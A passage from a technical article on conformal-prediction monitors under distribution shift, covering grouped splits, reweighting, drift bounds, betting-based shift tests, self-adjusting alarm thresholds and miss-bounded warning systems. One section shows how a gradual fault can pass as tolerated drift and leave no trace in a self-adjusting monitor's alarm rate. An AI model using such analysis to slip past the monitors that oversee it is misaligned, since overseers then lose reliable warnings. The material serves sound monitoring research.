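Attackers break exchangeability on purpose, but ordinary changes break it more often. When a factory installs a new type of machine, or people start using an image generator that didn't exist at calibration time, the inputs stop resembling the calibration set. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how such changes affect certified classifiers that detect machine faults from sound and certified classifiers that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images.

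The sound data cover seven types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and valves, with 200 recordings of each, half of them anomalous. The image data contain 800 real images and 100 fakes from each of seven generators. A group is one type of machine or one generator.

The classifier scores each input, accepts those at or below a threshold as normal or real, and leaves the rest undecided, for example so a person can inspect them. An error is an accepted input that is actually anomalous or fake. The rules certify, with 90% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that the share of errors among accepted inputs stays within a chosen budget. For each candidate threshold, a rule computes an upper confidence bound on that share, such as the Clopper–Pearson bound, corrected for trying many thresholds. It then picks the highest threshold whose bound is within the budget.

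This calibration set includes labelled anomalies and fakes, unlike a novelty monitor's, so the certificate concerns missed dangers. But the certified rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases accepted, so it can be low simply because anomalies are rare. The share of novel cases among those that a hospital's monitor passes can be low for the same reason.

### Random splits and grouped splits

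To isolate the effect of new groups, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups that differed in how common anomalies were, how well the score separated them and how high the scores were overall. For a random split, they pooled all six groups and divided the data between calibration and testing. For a grouped split, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. They ran 100 trials of each kind and counted how often the error share in testing exceeded the budget. The certificates allow this in up to 10% of trials.

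| Bound and budget | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting bound, 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting bound, 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |

Across all settings, the certified rules exceeded their budget in at most 1% of trials under random splits and in 9–30% under grouped splits. Both kinds of split used the same bounds and the same six groups, so testing on new groups caused the difference.

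The abstract gives the 9–30% figure for "unseen machine types or generators", but it comes from the simulated groups. Results on the real data were more uneven. For machine sounds, the scores were so weak that the rules accepted almost nothing until the budget reached 40%. At that budget, holding out whole machine types raised overruns from 0–2% of runs to 18–26% for three of the four scores. For images, holding out generators raised Clopper–Pearson overruns from zero to 2% of runs at a 10% budget and to 6% at a 20% budget, both within the permitted 10% of runs.

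The image figures are low partly because they average over which generators Zhou and Wang held out. Three generators produced the fakes that were hardest to recognize. No run that tested on at most one of these exceeded the 20% budget, but 21% of runs that tested on two did, as did every run that tested on all three. For sounds, essentially all the overruns came from runs that tested on valves. With one of the scores, 63% of those runs exceeded the 40% budget, and no other runs did.

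Zhou and Wang also computed a threshold for each calibration group and deployed the strictest. This prevented most overruns (last column of the table), but at a budget of 10% the Clopper–Pearson rule then accepted 2% of inputs instead of 62%. They note that the method carries no guarantee for unseen groups. Even if the groups were exchangeable, a new one would be harder than all three calibration groups with probability 1/4.

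### What a random split can test

Shuffling a pool of data makes every order equally likely, which is the definition of exchangeability. The calibration and test parts of a random split are therefore exchangeable wherever the pool came from, even if it mixes data from two factories. If a certificate fails too often on random splits, its proof or code is faulty. Zhou and Wang use random splits to rule out such faults, and in 3,000 runs on real scores the certified rules exceeded their budget twice. Passing this test is no evidence about how the rules perform on inputs from outside the pool.

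*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reports results for one method on the same data with and without shuffling. The task was to predict electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 points over two and a half years, with a coverage target of 90%. The prediction intervals contained 85.2% of the outcomes in the original order and 89.9% after shuffling. Shuffling had removed the drift, so a developer who tested only on shuffled data would have concluded that the method worked.

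### How exchangeability fails in use

A harmless recording from a new factory is, strictly, a novel input, but the operator will still consider an alarm on it false. The important measure in practice is how often the monitor flags inputs that people at the new site would consider ordinary.

The false-alarm rate can rise or fall at a new site or with new users. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured a rise while monitoring a classifier that labels prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe. The alarm compared the classifier's latest scores with a fixed reference sample. Its false-alarm rate was 4.3% on traffic like the reference sample, but 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing. Recalibrating on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Leong set the threshold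 using trial runs instead of a conformal theorem, but it relied on the same assumption that future harmless traffic will resemble past harmless traffic. Leong tested only one classifier this way, and first removed the harmless prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, which included 62% of the creative writing.

A fall in scores can be worse than a rise. Suppose routine inputs have scores with a standard Gaussian distribution, dangerous inputs score 2 higher on average, and the alarm sounds when a score exceeds 1.645. At a new factory, the microphone is farther from the machines, which lowers every score by 0.5. At another, background noise raises every score by 0.5.

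| Change in all scores | Routine inputs flagged | Dangerous inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 13% | 20% |
| None | 5% | 36% |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 56% |

The noisy factory gets more than twice as many false alarms, and its staff will probably complain. At the quiet factory, the monitor misses more than half of the dangerous inputs, but nobody has a reason to investigate because there are fewer false alarms than the certificate allows.

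Correlated frames cause a different problem. Suppose a developer calibrates on 19 nearly identical frames from one video, with α = 0.05. A new video has about an even chance of scoring higher than the first, so the false-alarm probability is about 50% instead of 5%, and the alarm goes off on either all of the new video's frames or none of them. If the calibration video happened to be unusual, the threshold will be too high, and the monitor will raise few false alarms but miss more novel inputs. Splitting the frames of all videos at random would hide the problem, because each test frame would have near-copies in the calibration set.

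The system's own actions can also change its inputs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes ordinary shift, in which the new distribution is fixed in advance, from feedback covariate shift, in which it depends on the data already collected. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting systems that keep correcting themselves from their recent errors, with a monitor that tracks the same errors. In simulations where the data source did not change, feedback caused false alarms. The monitor raised one in all 60 runs while the system was still learning how noisy its data were, but in 1 to 3 runs when they fixed the noise estimate. After a lasting change in the data, the system adapted within one forecasting period and its errors returned to normal, so they no longer gave the monitor evidence of the change. The errors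 of an uncorrected copy of the model stayed high.

Finally, people and filters select which inputs reach the calibration set or the monitor. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives the example of drug discovery, where chemists test compounds with structures they favor and only tested compounds enter the calibration data. If a factory archives only clean recordings, the calibration scores will be too low and false alarms will rise. If it archives mainly recordings someone had reason to inspect, the scores will be too high, so false alarms will fall and misses will rise. A filter that discards odd inputs before they reach the monitor also reduces alarms, but the monitor then does not protect against whatever the filter wrongly lets through as typical.

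Selection can reduce coverage well below its target. On election night, for example, the counties that report first are not a random sample. Barber and colleagues calibrated on 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes in the other 1,957. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the actual change in 74.3% of those counties.

### Robustness needs knowledge of the shift

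Two of the four misconceptions that Jessica Hullman lists concern distribution shift, and one of them is that the score itself makes conformal prediction robust to it. Some medical papers describe the score as if it measured, in absolute terms, how strange a new patient is. In the methods Hullman discusses, the score usually measures how poorly a candidate diagnosis fits the model's output, and the threshold comes from past patients. A novelty monitor's score is intended to measure strangeness, but its threshold also comes from old data. If routine inputs shift, their scores may rise while the threshold stays fixed, so the false alarm rate may exceed 5%.

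The other misconception is that newer methods provide robustness without any assumptions. Hullman replies that even the least demanding of them require the user to specify which shifts to cover, and that there is no "knowledge-free" way around the problem. The repairs below require different kinds of knowledge. (Methods that adjust the threshold online learn from errors as they occur, which brings difficulties of its own.)

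### Reweighting the calibration set

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the engineer knows how the distribution of inputs has changed. For a novelty monitor, let w(x) be the density of routine inputs at the new site divided by the density of calibration inputs, both at x. The weighted p-value, which Jin and Candès also use to detect outliers, is

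p(x) = [w(x) + sum of w over calibration examples scoring at least as high as x] / [w(x) + sum of w over all calibration examples].

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. (Jin and Candès also break ties at random.)

The proof adapts the ranking argument. In the pool of calibration examples and new input, each member z is now the new input with probability proportional to w(z), rather than with equal probability. An input sets off the alarm if its weighted p-value is at most α. Among the members that would do so, the lowest-scoring one has a p-value that counts the weight of all of them, so together they hold at most a share α of the total weight. The new input is therefore one of them with probability at most α.

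Every kind of routine input that occurs at the new site must have some chance of appearing in the calibration data. For prediction intervals, the relationship between inputs and outcomes must also stay the same. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, after oversampling some of the measurements. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of outcomes. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by a ratio estimated from unlabelled inputs raised it to 91.0%.

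Weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set, which is commonly estimated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If 90 examples have weight 1 and ten have weight 10, the sum is 190 and the effective size is about 33 instead of 100. The weights also limit which inputs the monitor can flag. In this example, an input with weight above 10 always has a p-value above 10/200, so at α = 0.05 the monitor can never flag it, however high its score.

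Novelty detection is particularly at risk when the engineer estimates the ratio from incoming traffic. If that traffic contains a cluster of novel inputs, the estimate may give the cluster high weights, as if it were part of the new routine, and suppress the alarms it should cause.

Estimation can also fail without visible signs. Leong estimated the ratio for four safety classifiers by training a second model to distinguish old prompts from new ones, using the hundreds or thousands of numbers each classifier uses to represent a prompt. For three of the four, the second model separated the two sets perfectly. Every calibration prompt then received the minimum permitted weight, and because the weights were equal, they corrected almost nothing. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which an engineer could easily mistake for success. After Leong compressed the representations to 32 numbers,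 coverage for one classifier, Llama Guard, rose from 55.5% to 88.5% on a collection of jailbreak prompts, against a target of 90%.

Leong's experiment shows how a common shortcut can fail, but it does not test Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so more than the inputs had changed, and the experiment used a simplified version of the weighting formula.

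Batches of inputs raise a further problem. Jin and Candès show that weighted p-values can lack the form of dependence used to prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with ordinary conformal p-values, so they had to construct a new procedure to control the false discovery rate.

### Bounding the damage from drift

Barber and colleagues' approach works when the engineer doesn't know the new distribution but believes it is close to the old one. The engineer gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, usually with more weight on recent examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this fixed-weight conformal prediction. Applied to a monitor, the theorem gives

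false-alarm rate ≤ α + (sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after the new input and example i are swapped. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. If the data are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new input. In that case, with 99 equally weighted examples whose distributions are each 0.02 from the new input's, the bound rises from 5% to just under 9%.

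If the distribution drifts by at most ε per time step and the engineer multiplies the weights by ρ for each step into the past, the extra term is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this bound is two percentage points. If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, the extra term is at most ρᵏ, which for ρ = 0.99 is about five percentage points after 300 steps.

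Forgetting faster tightens both bounds but leaves less data. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + sum of wᵢ). With ρ = 0.99, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however long the history. With ρ = 0.9, it cannot fall below 0.1, so a monitor set to 5% would never raise an alarm. If all the weights are zero, the extra term vanishes, but the p-value is always 1 and the monitor cannot raise an alarm.

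On the electricity data in their original order, weights with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. But the bound is only as reliable as the engineer's assumption about the drift, ε. Barber and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, nobody can predict whether a violation of exchangeability will push coverage above or below its target. A monitor's false-alarm rate may therefore move in either direction. They also state that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if a new input comes from a distribution unlike anything in the calibration data.

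### Testing exchangeability over time

A third approach is to watch for failures of exchangeability and respond to them. If the inputs are exchangeable, and each new one joins the calibration set after its test, the successive p-values (with ties broken at random) are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A sequential test treats this as a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, after each p-value p, has their wealth multiplied by

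1 + e(p − 0.5),

where e is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to sit out. The gambler must choose e before seeing p. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, a 1939 result, then says that the probability of the wealth ever reaching c dollars is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the test runs. If the p-values start to cluster around 0.1, a gambler who bets on small ones multiplies their wealth by about 1.4 each time, and 1 dollar becomes 100 after 14 inputs.

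An ordinary test of this kind also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, its predictions may remain reliable, but a new microbe that is especially severe in children would make them unsafe. WATCH runs two tests. One monitors only the patients' characteristics, and when it detects a shift, WATCH starts estimating density ratios and reweighting its calibration data. The other bets on weighted p-values computed from prediction errors. The second test's 1/c bound on false alarms holds if outcomes depend on patients' characteristics as before and the estimated ratio is correct, so an alarm means that at least one of these conditions has probably failed.

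Prinster and colleagues limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% and simulated harmful changes on three datasets. The weighted test took 116 to 190 observations on average to respond, compared with 537 to 803 for an older method that tracks the error rate directly. Even the faster test would respond only after more than a hundred patients on average, and it requires each patient's true outcome. Early versions of the paper omitted from the main theorem the condition that each observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. A counterexample with three observations showed that some restriction of this kind was necessary. Prinster and colleagues report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

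The 1/c bound fails when the data are correlated for reasons other than a real change. Han and colleagues' systems forecast 96 steps ahead at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. In a simulation with no real change, the gambler's wealth crossed a threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh targets, and in 58 or 59 when the targets overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a monitor with fixed, correct settings, but left far fewer observations.

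A test can also miss a very large change. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of numbers x and y, each with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of one half. The score depended on how likely y was given x. When both averages moved from 0 to 2, the gambler's wealth exceeded 10²⁵⁵. When the average of x moved to 20 and that of y to 10, the p-values remained uniform, so no strategy for betting on them could have detected the change. The relationship between x and y had stayed the same, so predictions of y from x were still valid and missing the change would not harm a predictor. However, a novelty monitor that used the same score would miss inputs unlike any it had seen before.

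An alarm also does not indicate how much harm a shift is doing. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight, and the strength of their signals was almost uncorrelated with the loss of coverage.

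### The apparent paradox

A novelty monitor is meant to detect inputs that break exchangeability, yet its guarantee assumes exchangeability. Hennhöfer and colleagues specify that the assumption has to hold under the null hypothesis, which for a monitor means when the new input is normal. As in any statistical test, the false-alarm rate describes what happens when the null hypothesis is true, and an alarm is evidence that it is false. A novel input can therefore break exchangeability without invalidating the guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't cover novel inputs.

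An operator takes "normal" to mean that there is nothing to worry about, but in the theorem it means exchangeable with the calibration data. The two meanings may coincide where the developer collected that data, but they diverge as routine inputs change. An alarm on a harmless recording from a new microphone then correctly indicates a lack of exchangeability, even though there is no danger. The recording can have exactly the same p-value as one from a failing machine.

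To find out whether the monitor's threshold suits a new site, someone there has to inspect a random sample of inputs, decide which are routine and count how many of those the monitor flags. A monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate should flag about ten of 200 routine inputs. If it flags 30, or none, the threshold is wrong for that site, and those 200 inputs can be used to recalibrate it.

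## Self-adjusting alarm thresholds: a steady alarm rate read as proof that nothing changed

Recalibrating a monitor at a new site takes people who can inspect inputs and decide which are routine. A self-adjusting threshold avoids that work by rising after each input that triggers an alarm and falling after each one that doesn't. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the best-known rule of this kind, adaptive conformal inference, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They designed it for prediction sets, where the true outcome becomes known after each prediction. The next set is wider if the outcome fell outside the last one and slightly narrower if it fell inside. In forecasts of stock market volatility with a 90% target, a method without this adjustment failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to 90%.

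A novelty monitor usually has no outcomes to learn from, but an engineer can apply the same rule by counting alarms instead of errors. In the simplest version, the engineer chooses a target alarm rate α and a gain η, which sets how fast the threshold moves. Each alarm raises the threshold by η(1 − α), and each input that sets off no alarm lowers it by ηα. With α = 5% and η = 0.05, those steps are 0.0475 and 0.0025. One alarm offsets 19 inputs without one, so the threshold stays level only if about one input in 20 sets off an alarm.

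### Why the alarm rate approaches its target

Let q₁, q₂, … be the successive thresholds, and let e be 1 for an alarm and 0 for a silence. Both movements then follow one formula:

new q = old q + η(e − α).

Now add up the changes over T inputs. Every threshold between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

last q − first q = η × (number of alarms − αT).

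Dividing by ηT gives

alarm rate − α = (last q − first q) / (ηT).

If all scores lie in a fixed range, the threshold cannot move far outside it. The threshold falls when it is above the highest possible score, because no input sets off an alarm, and rises when it is below the lowest, because every input does. The gap between the alarm rate and its target equals the threshold's net change divided by the product of the gain and the number of inputs, so the maximum gap shrinks as inputs accumulate. With scores between 0 and 10 and a gain of 0.05, the alarm rate is within about 2 percentage points of its target after 10,000 inputs and within about 0.2 points after 100,000.

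The argument uses no probability at all. It doesn't need exchangeability, and it works even if an adversary picks every input.

Gibbs and Candès's own version doesn't need bounded scores, because it adjusts the error level instead of the threshold, and the level cannot move far outside 0 to 1. Once the level drops below zero, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, which in a monitor means that no input can raise an alarm. With their step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 5%, eleven alarms in a row would push the level below zero, and the monitor would then raise no alarm for the next nine inputs, however extreme their scores.

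### All alarms, correct or not

In Gibbs and Candès, the rate that approaches its target is a rate of real errors, because someone has checked each prediction against the outcome. If alarms replace errors, the same proof covers only how often the monitor raises an alarm, not how many of those alarms are correct.

Suppose 20% of inputs become dangerous and stay that way. A monitor held to a 5% alarm rate flags five inputs in every 100, so it misses at least 15 of the 20 dangerous ones, even if every alarm is correct. If all inputs become dangerous, it misses 95% of them. In both cases the operator sees the same 5% alarm rate as when nothing is wrong.

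People who build such monitors often describe the output as a false-alarm rate. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes its anomaly score for industrial signals as "directly interpretable as a false alarm rate". The method adapts by reweighting past scores, not by the rule above, and the paper notes that those scores should ideally come from normal operation. A fault that lasts long enough to fill the recent record can violate that condition.

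### What a fault leaves in the alarm record

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, August 2026) calculates how much evidence a fault can produce under the threshold rule. If the target alarm rate is 5%, the gain is 0.05 and a fault permanently raises every score by 1, the alarm rate jumps at first, and the threshold climbs until it is about 1 unit higher than it would otherwise have been. Each alarm leaves the threshold 0.05 higher than no alarm would, so the climb takes 1/0.05 = 20 extra alarms. The rate then returns to 5%, although the fault is still there.

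In general, a jump of size δ produces δ/η extra alarms, to within one alarm, however long the fault lasts. The proof compares two copies of the monitor run on the same random noise, one with the fault and one without. Whenever only one copy sounds an alarm, the remaining gap shrinks by exactly η. Atarmla simulated six jump sizes, with 50 runs each and a 10% target, and the count matched the formula exactly in every run.

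A gradual fault is harder to notice. If scores rise by c per input, the threshold has to rise by c per input on average to keep up. That requires η × (alarm rate − α) = c, so

alarm rate = α + c/η.

A drift of 0.0005 per input therefore gives a steady alarm rate of 5% + 1% = 6%, however far the scores have moved. After 10,000 inputs, the scores are 5 units higher and the monitor has raised about 600 alarms, compared with about 500 without drift. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a fixed threshold would by then trigger an alarm on practically every input. The formula holds until the drift c reaches η(1 − α), here 0.0475, where the alarm rate reaches 100%.

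The rate stays at 6% instead of returning to 5% because the long-run guarantee requires the threshold to stay within a fixed range, and an endless drift carries it out of any such range. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) removed this restriction by adding a correction based on the running total of past errors. That is an improvement for prediction sets, but in a novelty monitor it would eventually erase the extra percentage point, which is the only sign of the drift in the alarm rate.

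An operator can detect that sign by knowing how much the rate normally fluctuates. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the rate is steadier than it would be if alarms were independent. By Atarmla's formula, the rate over 1,000 inputs in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for independent alarms, so a rate of 6% stands out. In simulations with a 10% target and windows of 800 inputs, a check that used the correct standard deviation detected a drift that added 1.2 percentage points to the alarm rate in all 40 runs, while a check that assumed independent alarms detected it in none. But a drift ten times slower takes a window about ten times longer to detect, and a harmless drift of the same speed changes the alarm rate in the same way.

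### Faults that look like tolerated drift

That last difficulty affects every monitor that uses only scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a routine drift, a possible fault and random noise. The routine drift starts at zero and changes by at most v per input. The operator requires the probability of a false alarm to be at most α under any such drift. Atarmla proves that for any fault that starts at zero and changes by at most 2v per input, there is a routine drift under which the monitor detects the fault with probability at most α.

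The proof compares two situations. Let f be the fault's contribution to the scores over time.

1. The fault is present, and the routine drift is −f/2. The monitor sees −f/2 + f + noise, which is f/2 + noise.
2. There is no fault, and the routine drift is f/2. The monitor again sees f/2 + noise.

Both routine drifts change by at most v per input, so the operator has to tolerate both. The scores have the same distribution in the two situations, so the monitor is equally likely to report a fault in each. That probability is at most α in the second situation.

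For example, let v be 0.001. A worn bearing raises a machine's scores by 0.002 per recording while dust on the microphone lowers them by 0.001. The scores rise by a net 0.001, exactly as they would if the bearing were undamaged and the factory were slowly getting noisier.

The result assumes that the noise has the same distribution in both situations, that the monitor receives only the scores, and that the false-alarm limit holds for every tolerated drift. It doesn't assume exchangeability or any particular update rule. It is the total variation limit on detection, applied to two distributions at distance zero.

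It is also a worst case, as Atarmla acknowledges. A fault slower than v can pass for routine drift on its own. A fault between v and 2v is hidden only if routine drift opposes it, and without that drift a good monitor may catch it. Atarmla's statement that such faults are "invisible to any monitor" is too strong without that condition.

By contrast, the 20 extra alarms and the 6% rate apply to the threshold rule with a fixed gain and a single score, and their proofs assume independent noise. The formulas are only approximate for sliding-window thresholds and for Gibbs and Candès's version.

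Atarmla uses the gain to connect the two sets of results. At a gain of 0.05, the rule keeps its alarm rate within one percentage point of the target for any drift up to 0.0005 per input. If a certifier declares all such drift normal and requires every other check to tolerate it, faults of up to 0.001 per input can go undetected. A lower gain narrows this range but prolongs the disruption after a harmless change. A harmless jump of 1 unit causes 100 extra alarms at a gain of 0.01, compared with 20 at 0.05.

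### Keeping a fixed reference

Adaptation works well when the drift is harmless. At the noisy factory described earlier, where every score rose by 0.5, a fixed threshold flagged 13% of routine inputs indefinitely. A self-adjusting threshold with a gain of 0.05 would raise about ten extra alarms before its alarm rate returned to 5%. It would still flag a sudden, very unusual input.

The operator can let the threshold adapt and still record how far it has moved. In the drift example, a plot of the threshold would show a rise of about 5 units over 10,000 inputs while the alarm rate barely changed.

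A formal test can do the same job if its reference data stay fixed. The betting test for exchangeability described earlier adds each new input to its reference set, so after a shift the set fills with shifted data and later inputs look normal again. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares every input with the original reference set. Because that set is a finite sample, its errors affect every comparison and could make the gambler's winnings grow even without a shift. The test therefore subtracts an allowance for the likely error from each bet. With 2,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, the gambler profits only if the average p-value is more than 0.03 away from one half. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation 1, that requires a shift of about 0.11. The drift of 0.0005 per input passes that size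 after a little over 200 inputs, but detection takes longer because the winnings still have to build up.

This test was weak at detecting late shifts, because the gambler loses money on bets placed before the shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the gambler's starting money among many possible start dates, so that some of it is still untouched when the shift arrives. In the paper's experiments, this method detected shifts two to five times faster when they came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs.

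Atarmla objects that a fixed reference treats every shift as a fault, which is unhelpful when some drift is legitimate. That is correct if the test's alarm has to mean danger. But an operator can treat the alarm only as a reason to investigate why the scores moved, and the investigation can use information that the scores don't contain.

A detector with a fixed reference can also respond too late. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added gradual drift to the sensor readings of simulated walking robots and compared prediction errors with a baseline recorded before the drift. The detectors missed drift below a sharp threshold. At one higher intensity, a one-legged robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had sounded, though this robot also fell in about half of runs with almost no drift. Atarmla cites these results as the empirical counterpart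 of the threshold analysis, but Hong's detectors didn't adjust themselves, so the results don't test Atarmla's formulas.

### Monitors that learn from outcomes

Outcomes can show whether a shift is harmful, which scores alone can't. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes tracking a deployed model's errors and raising an alarm when they exceed a tolerated level. In its simulations, exchangeability tests often missed shifts that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percent.

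*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) applies the idea to a question-answering service whose documents sit in several private collections. A language model at each collection scores the possible answers, and a central hub combines the scores into a set of plausible answers. A miss is a set that omits the correct answer. Calibration data give an upper bound on the miss rate, called the allowance, and an imaginary gambler bets that the miss rate exceeds it. With an allowance of 10%, one possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.9 after a miss and by 0.9 otherwise, which breaks even on average if exactly 10% of sets are misses. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 40 times its starting value. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, and half of that covers the chance that unlucky calibration data made the allowance too low.

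Dubey and Huo tested the monitor on recorded scores from a small Qwen2.5 model answering ten-option exam questions. After 500 questions, most runs switched to a single subject, and a separate audit determined whether the switch had raised the miss rate above the allowance. All 210 runs with a harmful switch set off the alarm within 5,000 questions, while none of the 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch did.

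They also ran online conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting its threshold, on the same scores:

| | Misses, no switch | Misses after switch to philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-adjusting threshold | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Fixed threshold | 12.6% | 48.6% |

The self-adjusting method kept the miss rate it promises, and that rate counts real misses, not just alarms. But an operator who watched only it would see almost no sign of a change that nearly quadrupled the fixed system's misses. The method kept the rate steady by returning about nine of the ten options, which makes its answers of little use.

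The test favored the monitor in some respects. Each subject had only 30 questions, which the runs reused, and most harmful switches raised the miss rate far above the allowance. In simulations with a 10% allowance, the monitor detected a rise to 14.6% in about 99% of runs but a rise to 12.3% in only 60%.

Every question the gambler bets on also needs a confirmed answer. For a novelty monitor, this means finding out what happened after inputs that raised no alarm as well as after those that did. If staff investigate only the alarms, they never count the dangers the monitor missed. They don't have to check every input, because Dubey and Huo's guarantee still holds if the operator decides before each input arrives whether to check it, and bets only on the checked ones.

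## Driver, flight and fire warnings: bounding misses with examples of danger

A developer who has examples of danger can calibrate on those instead of on normal inputs. The conformal theorem then limits misses instead of false alarms.

Suppose a developer collects 19 dangerous cases and gives each a danger score, higher for cases that look more dangerous. The monitor sounds an alarm whenever a new input scores at least as high as the lowest of the 19, so it misses a new danger only if that danger scores below all of them. If the new danger is exchangeable with the 19, the probability of a miss is at most 1/20, or 5%, by the same ranking argument used for false alarms.

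The false-alarm rate now has no bound, because the proof doesn't involve safe inputs. A monitor that raised an alarm on every input would miss no dangerous inputs. A useful monitor's false-alarm rate depends on how well its score separates safe inputs from dangerous ones. If safe inputs' scores follow a standard Gaussian distribution and dangerous inputs' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2, a threshold that misses exactly 5% of dangerous inputs flags 36% of safe ones. With a shift of 3, such a threshold flags 9%.

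### Driver alerts and robot grasping

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this idea to cars and robots. They call a warning system ε-safe if

P(warning | the situation will become unsafe without a warning) ≥ 1 − ε.

In the driving example, software predicts where nearby cars will move over the next few seconds. A situation counts as unsafe if another car will actually come too close. The warning system can't observe that yet, so it compares the predicted distance with the distances the same software predicted in past situations that became unsafe. The miss bound holds even if the software predicts badly.

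The method needs about 1/ε dangerous examples, or about 20 for a 5% limit on misses. Luo and colleagues prove that with T dangerous examples, any ε-safe system that relies only on the ranking of scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine examples and ε = 5%, it must give a warning in at least half of safe situations. With 19, this minimum falls to zero, although a poor score can still cause many false alarms. Luo and colleagues suggest using about 30 examples in practice.

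The tests used two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, with about 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. "Unsafe" meant closer than a chosen distance, with extra weight on anything in the car's direction of travel, so these figures are not rates of missed crashes.

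For robot grasping, the system had to warn when a gripper would fail to pick up a simulated object. With a 5% miss target, it missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With a 10% target, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the system still met its miss targets, but only by warning on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

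The bound on misses doesn't depend on how common danger is, because the calibration uses only dangerous cases. A developer can therefore collect these cases deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary use.

### One driver and a fleet

Luo and colleagues explain that this guarantee is more useful to an individual driver than to a company with a large fleet. Most drivers will face at most one collision, so they have little reason to care whether missed warnings tend to occur together. This matters to the company because the guarantee doesn't prevent many warnings from failing at once.

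The company can still rely on the bound on average misses. If it faces 1,000 dangers, each exchangeable with the calibration cases, the expected number of misses is at most 50, however strongly the misses are linked. But an average of 50 could also come from a 95% chance of missing none and a 5% chance of missing all 1,000.

Misses are linked even when the dangers are independent, because every vehicle uses the same threshold. With 19 calibration cases and no ties, the chance of missing the first danger is 1/20. If the system does miss it, the threshold is probably too high, and the chance of missing the next one rises to 2/21, or nearly 10%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of coverage for a batch of cases that share a calibration set. For a fleet that meets 100 independent dangers, it gives:

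| | Chance of no misses | Chance of more than 10 misses |
|---|---|---|
| If each miss were an independent 5% event | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| One shared set of 19 calibration cases | 16% | 13% |

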